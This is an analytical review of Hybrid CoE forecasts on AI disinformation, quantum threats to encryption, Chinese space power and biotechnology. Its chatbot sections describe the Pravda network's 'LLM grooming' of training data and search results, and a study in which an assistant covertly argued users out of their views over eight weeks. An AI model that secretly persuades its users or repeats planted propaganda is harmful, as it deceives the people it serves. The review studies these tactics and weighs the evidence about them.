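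Hanhijärvi nevertheless thinks that the volume and aggressiveness of Russian campaigns give them considerable potential to influence societies. She may be right, since repetition might wear down trust even when each item has few readers, but the paper offers little evidence for this view. She also reports that leaked documents show Russian operators counting Western media attention as a "metric of success". They presumably use this measure because they can't show that they have changed voters' minds.

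The EU's figures also suggest that AI affects the volume of influence operations first. EEAS recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025. Of these, 147 (27%) involved AI, up from 41 a year earlier, though some of the increase could come from analysts getting better at spotting AI. EEAS warns that the sample isn't representative. It doesn't cover every region or language, and 88% of the recorded activity was on X, partly because data is easier to get from X than from other platforms.

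EEAS describes the purpose of all this material as "not precision but presence". Attackers use AI to keep their stories circulating, often without a clearly defined audience, which is close to the opposite of hyper-personalized targeting. Trend Report 6 was right that AI would bring industrial scale, but so far attackers have mostly used AI to produce more of the same content for everyone.

### The Pravda network and chatbots

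An operation that can't attract readers might still reach people through the chatbots they use. The Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, consists of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts it at about 150 sites, with more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming". It means filling the web with false claims in the hope that they will enter the training data of the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots or appear in the chatbots' search results.

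In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Hanhijärvi largely accepts the grooming explanation. She admits that it is difficult to prove this is the network's strategy, but treats citations of its sites by chatbots, Wikipedia articles and notes on X as a sign that it has successfully manipulated training data. That inference is too strong, because a chatbot connected to a search engine can cite a page it has just found, so the citation is weak evidence of what was in its training data.

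Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested a different explanation, data voids. These are topics on which reliable sources have published very little, so a search brings up whatever else exists. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 prompts to four separate instances each of ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 in both Manchester and Bern, which gave 416 answers. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, three dealt with widely debunked claims, and five closely followed obscure stories on Pravda sites.

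Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used the site to back up the claim. Nearly all the citations came from narrow prompts about details that mainstream media hadn't covered. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of prompt. They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting some answers in which the chatbot had identified the claim as disinformation.

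Their study is the more transparent of the two, and its low figures are more impressive because ten of the 13 prompts were narrow, the kind a chatbot is most likely to get wrong. But the study is small and used only English, whereas the Pravda network also publishes in languages such as Irish and Welsh, which have far less competing material. The two explanations can also both be true. A propagandist who can't outweigh the major news organizations on a popular subject can still fill the gap on one that few others cover, and the researchers accept that someone may create data voids deliberately. Lawfare accepts both explanations, attributing some chatbot errors to laundered stories that drift into search results and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems.

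The evidence therefore supports a modest risk on obscure topics, but doesn't show that Russia has contaminated the training data of the main models. The study came out in October 2025, after Hanhijärvi had finished collecting data, so she could not have used it. EEAS was more careful in March 2026 and wrote only that the network is "suspected" of grooming.

### Does personal targeting persuade people?

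The forecast of hyper-personalized targeting assumes that a message tailored to one person will influence that person more than a generic one. Two large experiments from 2026 are relevant to this assumption, though neither compared tailored messages with untailored ones.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate a policy position from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rate it again. AI shifted their views 4.6 points further than elite debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate test with real money, it raised more for charity than canvassers who worked for a fundraising firm.

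This supports the Centre's general worry about AI and persuasion, but the apparent reason for the AI's advantage weakens the forecast about targeting. The AI was apparently more persuasive because it supplied more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers forced it to write as briefly and slowly as a person, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters they had coached. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The AI's lead also held across nearly all the groups of participants they examined, so a campaign may gain little by working out which group somebody belongs to.

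Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that making many claims may work because it raises the chance of hitting on the argument a particular person finds convincing. If so, targeting could still help an attacker who has room for only one short post, by reaching that argument sooner. But an attacker with a chatbot that can make many claims would not need a database like Zhenhua's. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

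Those participants had agreed to talk, typically for 14 minutes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 American voters a custom-built assistant. For one group, the assistant quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

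The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point in a vote on the policy, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. One reason for the gap is that the covert assistant had few opportunities to raise the subject. Four in ten users in the covert group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. Brief mentions also seem to persuade less than a full argument. Users who were likely to get more mentions did get more, but their opinions shifted no further. The covert group also found the assistant slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

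This assistant had many of the capabilities the Centre feared. It knew each user's position and could draw on preferences that many users had brought from their previous chatbot, but this was not enough to get users to listen. Velez and colleagues add that existing research on political microtargeting has found similarly modest effects. Their experiment most closely resembles a company, or a government with power over one, secretly instructing a popular chatbot. It is less informative about fake accounts on social media. A more forceful instruction or special training might have worked better, but with a greater risk of discovery. Even a small effect could also matter in a very close election.

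Personal data may still be useful for choosing whom to approach, or for intimidating dissidents, which doesn't require persuading them. Hanhijärvi reports that actors linked to China have asked AI tools how to collect real-time data about dissidents. But the forecast in Trend Report 6 looks too confident about using such data to change the minds of millions of voters.

### AI agents and the Centre's advice

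Hanhijärvi's own forecast is that hostile actors may use AI agents to automate several stages of a campaign, from producing content to running fake accounts, and that misleading material could become more widespread, more personal and harder to detect and trace. She gives no date or probability.

Attackers already have plenty of posts, so agents that only produce more would add little. Agents would matter more if they could find receptive people, win their trust over weeks and draw them into the long conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues found so effective. GoLaxy's system appears to be a step in that direction. How much the forecast matters probably depends on whether strangers would put up with such approaches, which is still unknown.

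Hanhijärvi recommends that governments combine AI detection tools with human judgement, since fact-checking works best when people and software do it together. She wants closer cooperation between the public sector, private companies and civil society, because companies have much of the AI expertise. She also wants European and North American governments to share more information with each other and learn from Taiwan, which deals with large amounts of AI-generated propaganda. She calls for regulation and strong international norms, and warns that China and Russia are trying to shape the rules for AI.

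Most of her recommendations are sensible, if rather general, and she doesn't say which should come first. She notes that wide coverage of a weak campaign can make Russia look more influential than it is. This suggests that governments and journalists could also check how many real people a campaign has reached before they publicize it, though she doesn't propose this herself.

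## What does the Centre say about quantum technology, space and biotechnology?

The Centre has warned since 2020 that quantum computers could break much of today's encryption. Nobody has yet built one that can break the encryption used on the internet, but in 2026 AI found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, in a way the Centre's quantum paper didn't discuss. Since 2024, the Centre has also warned that satellites give China better intelligence and new ways to put pressure on other countries. Its technology scan listed biotechnology but didn't examine it in depth.

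### Five uses of quantum technology

In *Quantum sciences*, a companion to his HYFUTEC paper on AI, Thiele (2020) forecasts large improvements in computing, communication, cryptography, navigation and sensing. Quantum technology uses the behaviour of single atoms, electrons and particles of light, which can be in a mixture of states until somebody measures them. Thiele doesn't always distinguish between attackers and defenders, but all five uses could help both.

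| Use | For an attacker | For a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Breaking encryption, speeding up AI | Combining public and secret information to spot who plans an attack |
| Communication | Sending orders that Western intelligence can't intercept | Protecting links to satellites, power grids and nuclear plants |
| Cryptography | Reading messages collected years earlier | Replacing old encryption with methods that resist quantum computers |
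| Navigation | Steering drones or ships without GPS | Keeping transport running when someone jams GPS |
| Sensing | Finding NATO's submarines and stealth aircraft | Finding hidden objects, tunnels or gases |

Thiele expected usable quantum computers in 5 to 20 years, between 2025 and 2040, depending on the application. He gave governments up to ten years, until 2030, to deploy countermeasures. The Centre's technology forecasts rarely include dates, so these are welcome, but they don't fit together well, because if a powerful machine had arrived in 2025, a defence ready in 2030 would have been five years late.

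Thiele's worst case is a "silent takeover" of civilian and military infrastructure, which the evidence in the paper does not support. Breaking encryption would let an attacker read messages or impersonate a trusted user, but taking over a power grid also requires a way into its control systems and knowledge of how they work. Elsewhere in the paper, Thiele writes that attackers can hardly expect to hack into encrypted military servers and national infrastructure unchecked.

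### Why a quantum computer threatens encryption

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret over an open line. Each user publishes one key and keeps another private. In RSA, a common version, the public key contains a number *N*, the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. Multiplying the primes is easy, but an ordinary computer using published methods would take far too long to factor an *N* of 2,048 bits, or about 617 digits.

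In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to do it:

1. Choose a number *a* that has no factor in common with *N*.
2. Find the smallest *r* for which *a^r* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *N*.
3. If *r* is even, calculate *a^(r/2)* − 1 and *a^(r/2)* + 1. The factors they share with *N* usually reveal the primes. If they don't, start again with another *a*.

If *N* = 15 and *a* = 7, dividing 7, 49, 343 and 2,401 by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, so *r* is 4. 7² − 1 = 48 shares the factor 3 with 15, and 7² + 1 = 50 shares the factor 5.

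Only the search for *r* needs a quantum computer. Its basic units, qubits, can represent many exponents at once, and the computer makes the wrong answers largely cancel out before anyone measures the result. A similar method would break the other main kinds of public-key encryption in use today.

The danger starts before such a machine exists. A recording of an encrypted conversation usually includes the public values that the two computers used to agree on their key. Someone who stores the recording in 2026 and gets a quantum computer in 2040 could recover the key and read the conversation. Better encryption introduced in 2027 would protect only later messages. According to Thiele, several countries had already begun collecting foreign communications in the hope of decoding them within a decade. This matters most for information that must stay secret for a long time, such as the names of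 intelligence sources. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, are less urgent in this respect because nobody can forge one with a quantum computer until the computer exists.

### A more cautious forecast, and the position in 2026

Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University Munich took a calmer view a year later in Metis Studies' *Quantum technologies* (2021). He cites expert surveys from 2020 that suggested quantum technology was unlikely to revolutionize security policy by 2030. The experts ranked 21 technologies by their potential to disrupt strategic stability. AI-trained cyberattacks came first, quantum computing around the middle and quantum sensors last, although Sauer thinks sensors are the closest to military use.

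Sauer also disagrees with Thiele about quantum key distribution (QKD), in which two parties create an encryption key from particles of light and can detect anyone who listens in. Thiele writes that it "guarantees absolute security" and already works. Sauer accepts the theory, but points out that demonstrations had needed short cables or many relay stations, and that an attacker can target the equipment instead of the physics. He also found no public evidence for the powerful Chinese quantum radar that some in Washington had feared. Sauer is more convincing on both points. Despite his doubts, he wanted the German defence ministry to start planning its move to new encryption immediately, because he thought a breakthrough was more a question of "when" than "if".

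Quantum hardware had improved a lot by late 2026. Qubits make frequent errors, so engineers combine many physical qubits into a single, more reliable "logical" qubit. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) describes a machine that used 70 logical qubits for a task that would take ordinary supercomputers years. The company Quantinuum has reported a computation using a method that is both universal, meaning it can in principle run any quantum program, and fault-tolerant, meaning it keeps errors under control as it runs (Ur Rehman, 2026, *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation*).

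Neither result breaks RSA. Ur Rehman (2026) reports in *Alice & Bob Estimates 22,593 Qubits to Break RSA-2048* that another company, Alice & Bob, estimates that 22,593 of its "cat qubits", which are designed to suppress one type of error, could factor a 2,048-bit number in 3.14 days. No such machine exists, and the company making the estimate wants to build it. A better-known estimate by the researcher Craig Gidney is about a million qubits of a more common type. Ivezic (2026) objects in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* that even this estimate assumes a grid with no defective qubits.

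The early end of Thiele's range has therefore passed without a machine that can break RSA-2048, though the later dates could still prove right. The survey's doubts about 2030 still look reasonable for quantum computing, but they are less reassuring about encryption because quantum computers are not the only threat to it.

### AI finds another route

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. These flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so an attacker might be able to exploit them without a quantum computer. A quantum computer would be a new kind of machine for attacking cryptography whose mathematics is sound.

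OpenAI and Anthropic say that their findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes post-quantum cryptography as a family of algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. The standards also limit the danger because they rely on different mathematics. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) interprets the companies' statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent.

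But the companies haven't named the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the flaws expose private messages, signatures or both, or how much computing an attack would take. If the flaws expose messages, governments that have stored foreign traffic may be able to read some of it without waiting for a quantum computer.

The reaction suggests the findings are serious. The US National Security Agency had called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography on 2 December, and the companies say its announcement referred to their discoveries. Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own migration forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, and plan to finish critical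 systems sooner.

The new standards may also need replacing. In July, researchers working with an Anthropic model found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). HAWK was only a candidate standard and the attack affected no system in use, but the finding shows that AI can find faults in post-quantum designs too. This supports the NSA's advice, reported in Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), that organizations should be able to swap one algorithm for another quickly instead of trusting any single one.

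Thiele expected quantum computers to speed up AI, but neither he nor Sauer considered that AI might weaken encryption before quantum computers do. Thiele was still right to advise preparing early. He wanted 5G networks to resist quantum attacks from the outset, so that nobody would have to replace expensive equipment after ten or fifteen years. His preference for QKD looks weaker. QKD doesn't depend on a hard mathematical problem that AI might solve, but it needs special equipment at both ends, whereas most computers can get a new algorithm through a software update.

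For hybrid threats, the most worrying feature is that an attack could go unnoticed. An attacker who intercepts and decrypts a message doesn't have to break into the victim's computer, so there may be no intrusion to detect or attribute. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research. A hostile state that found the same weaknesses would have good reason to keep them secret.

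### What satellites add to China's intelligence

The Centre's Papers 21 and 22 both deal with China. Researchers at RAND Europe, a policy research institute, wrote them using published literature. *China and space* (Ellis, Ogden and Black, 2024) concentrates on intelligence. Some satellites photograph ships and bases, and others pick up radio and radar signals. One satellite passes over a given place only at intervals, so a large fleet lets analysts notice changes sooner. Navigation and communications satellites help commanders direct their own forces. Together these systems let China constantly watch the whole western Pacific, including Taiwan.

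This could help Chinese vessels find and harass foreign ships in disputed waters, which Ellis and colleagues count as a hybrid tactic. China also tracks other countries' satellites, so it can hide activities on the ground from them.

There is good evidence that China's satellite fleet has grown. China made 64 orbital launches in 2022, up from 22 in 2016 and not far behind the United States' 76. It has almost as many observation and reconnaissance satellites as all other countries combined, excluding the United States. Between August and October 2023 it launched nine Yaogan satellites, a classified type that can take images or collect signals. But Ellis and colleagues write that China hasn't yet fully achieved its aim of using satellites to support joint operations by its armed forces, and that its official policy of merging civilian and military work is "as much an ambition as a reality".

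Satellites also help defenders. Commercial satellite images helped American and British officials debunk Russian claims and expose planned "false flag" attacks in Ukraine. Ellis and colleagues think more satellite surveillance could make hybrid activity easier to attribute, if the public trusts the evidence. This differs from the Centre's usual expectation that new technology will help attackers hide.

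### From capability to coercion

In *Cross-cutting technologies in Chinese space activities*, Lebret, Ogden and Black (2024) argue that AI and quantum technology increase China's ability to coerce others. AI can analyse satellite images and automate manoeuvres in orbit. It also gives Beijing an excuse, because it could blame a machine error if a Chinese satellite damaged a European one. Tracking networks would probably still show whose satellite it was, so the excuse would hide only the intention. That may be enough for a hybrid attacker, since governments are reluctant to retaliate for something that could have been an accident. But the paper gives no example of China using this excuse.

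The quantum argument is less direct. China's Mozi satellite, launched in 2016, can establish encryption keys between ground stations 1,200 km apart, and Jinan-1, launched in 2022, generates keys up to three times as fast. Orders encrypted with such keys would make a coercive operation harder to discover, but they don't put pressure on anyone by themselves. Lebret and colleagues add that the prospect of quantum decryption gives China a reason to collect encrypted data from foreign space systems now. That is plausible, but they cite no actual case.

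The evidence about weapons and orbital hardware is firmer. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile, leaving more than 3,000 trackable pieces of debris. In 2021 it sent a missile carrying a hypersonic glide vehicle about 40,000 km on a partly orbital path. In early 2022 Shijian-21, a satellite with a robotic arm, towed a dead Chinese navigation satellite out of the way. The arm could also interfere with a working foreign satellite, but in all these tests China either targeted its own hardware or carried out a demonstration.

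Ellis and colleagues say that China conducts missions close to other countries' satellites, which they treat as a form of coercion, but they don't describe an incident. These close approaches deserve more attention than some of the quantum claims, because the experts in the survey Sauer cites ranked them third among the 21 technologies, well above quantum computing.

There is reason to doubt that China would use the most destructive options outside a war, because it is vulnerable itself. Debris has already damaged its Tiangong space station, and its jammers could disrupt its own navigation satellites. Lebret and colleagues report that China made only about 16% of the chips it needed, against a target of 70% by 2025. Jamming and cyberattacks look more likely than collisions because they are easier to reverse and deny.

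Economic dependence is a less overt form of pressure. China gave Pakistan a heavily subsidized signal from BeiDou, its alternative to GPS, and has applied to launch nearly 13,000 internet satellites under its Guo Wang project. A country that relied on these systems might hesitate to oppose Beijing in a crisis. Ellis and colleagues concede that China can't yet compete with Starlink, the American satellite internet service. MERICS's *Orbital geopolitics* argues that Europe still has a chance to offer an alternative before more countries become dependent.

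Paper 21's best example of this leverage is American. A Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet at Sevastopol failed after Elon Musk refused to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea. This shows that whoever controls a satellite network can affect a military operation, but not that China has done so.

Both papers would be stronger with more cases like this. The Centre has published one study that starts from events, Höyhtyä and Uusipaavalniemi's *The space domain and the Russo-Ukrainian war*, which examines how the two sides and others have used space during the war. Paper 22 presents the Strategic Support Force as the Chinese military's body for space, cyber and electronic operations, but China had dissolved it in April 2024, eight months before the paper appeared. Institut Montaigne's *China Trends 22* describes the three separate forces that replaced it, including one for space.

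### Biotechnology

The Centre's coverage of biotechnology is thin, although the technology was considered particularly relevant in the HYFUTEC project. Thiele and Schmid list it in their HYFUTEC summary but don't explain how a hybrid attacker might use it, and none of the Centre's Papers numbered 9 to 24 is about biotechnology or health.

Hybrid CoE's closest example to biotechnology, in Trend Report 6, concerns medical information, not biological weapons. In December 2020 attackers stole data from the European Medicines Agency, which was evaluating Covid-19 vaccines, then altered some of it and leaked it online. The material included confidential emails, diagrams of drug structures and correspondence about the evaluations. Candolin and her colleagues argue that such documents make good disinformation because their technical language can create mistrust among people who don't understand it.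 Real documents also make the false parts harder to spot, and an agency may have to reveal more confidential material to correct them.

The attack combined hacking with information manipulation, as the Centre would expect of a hybrid threat, but the report doesn't attribute it to a state. The report also cites a British assessment that APT29, a hacking group linked to Russian intelligence, attacked drug companies and vaccine researchers. These cases support a forecast that attackers will target biotechnology organizations, which is much narrower than one about what attackers could do with biotechnology itself.
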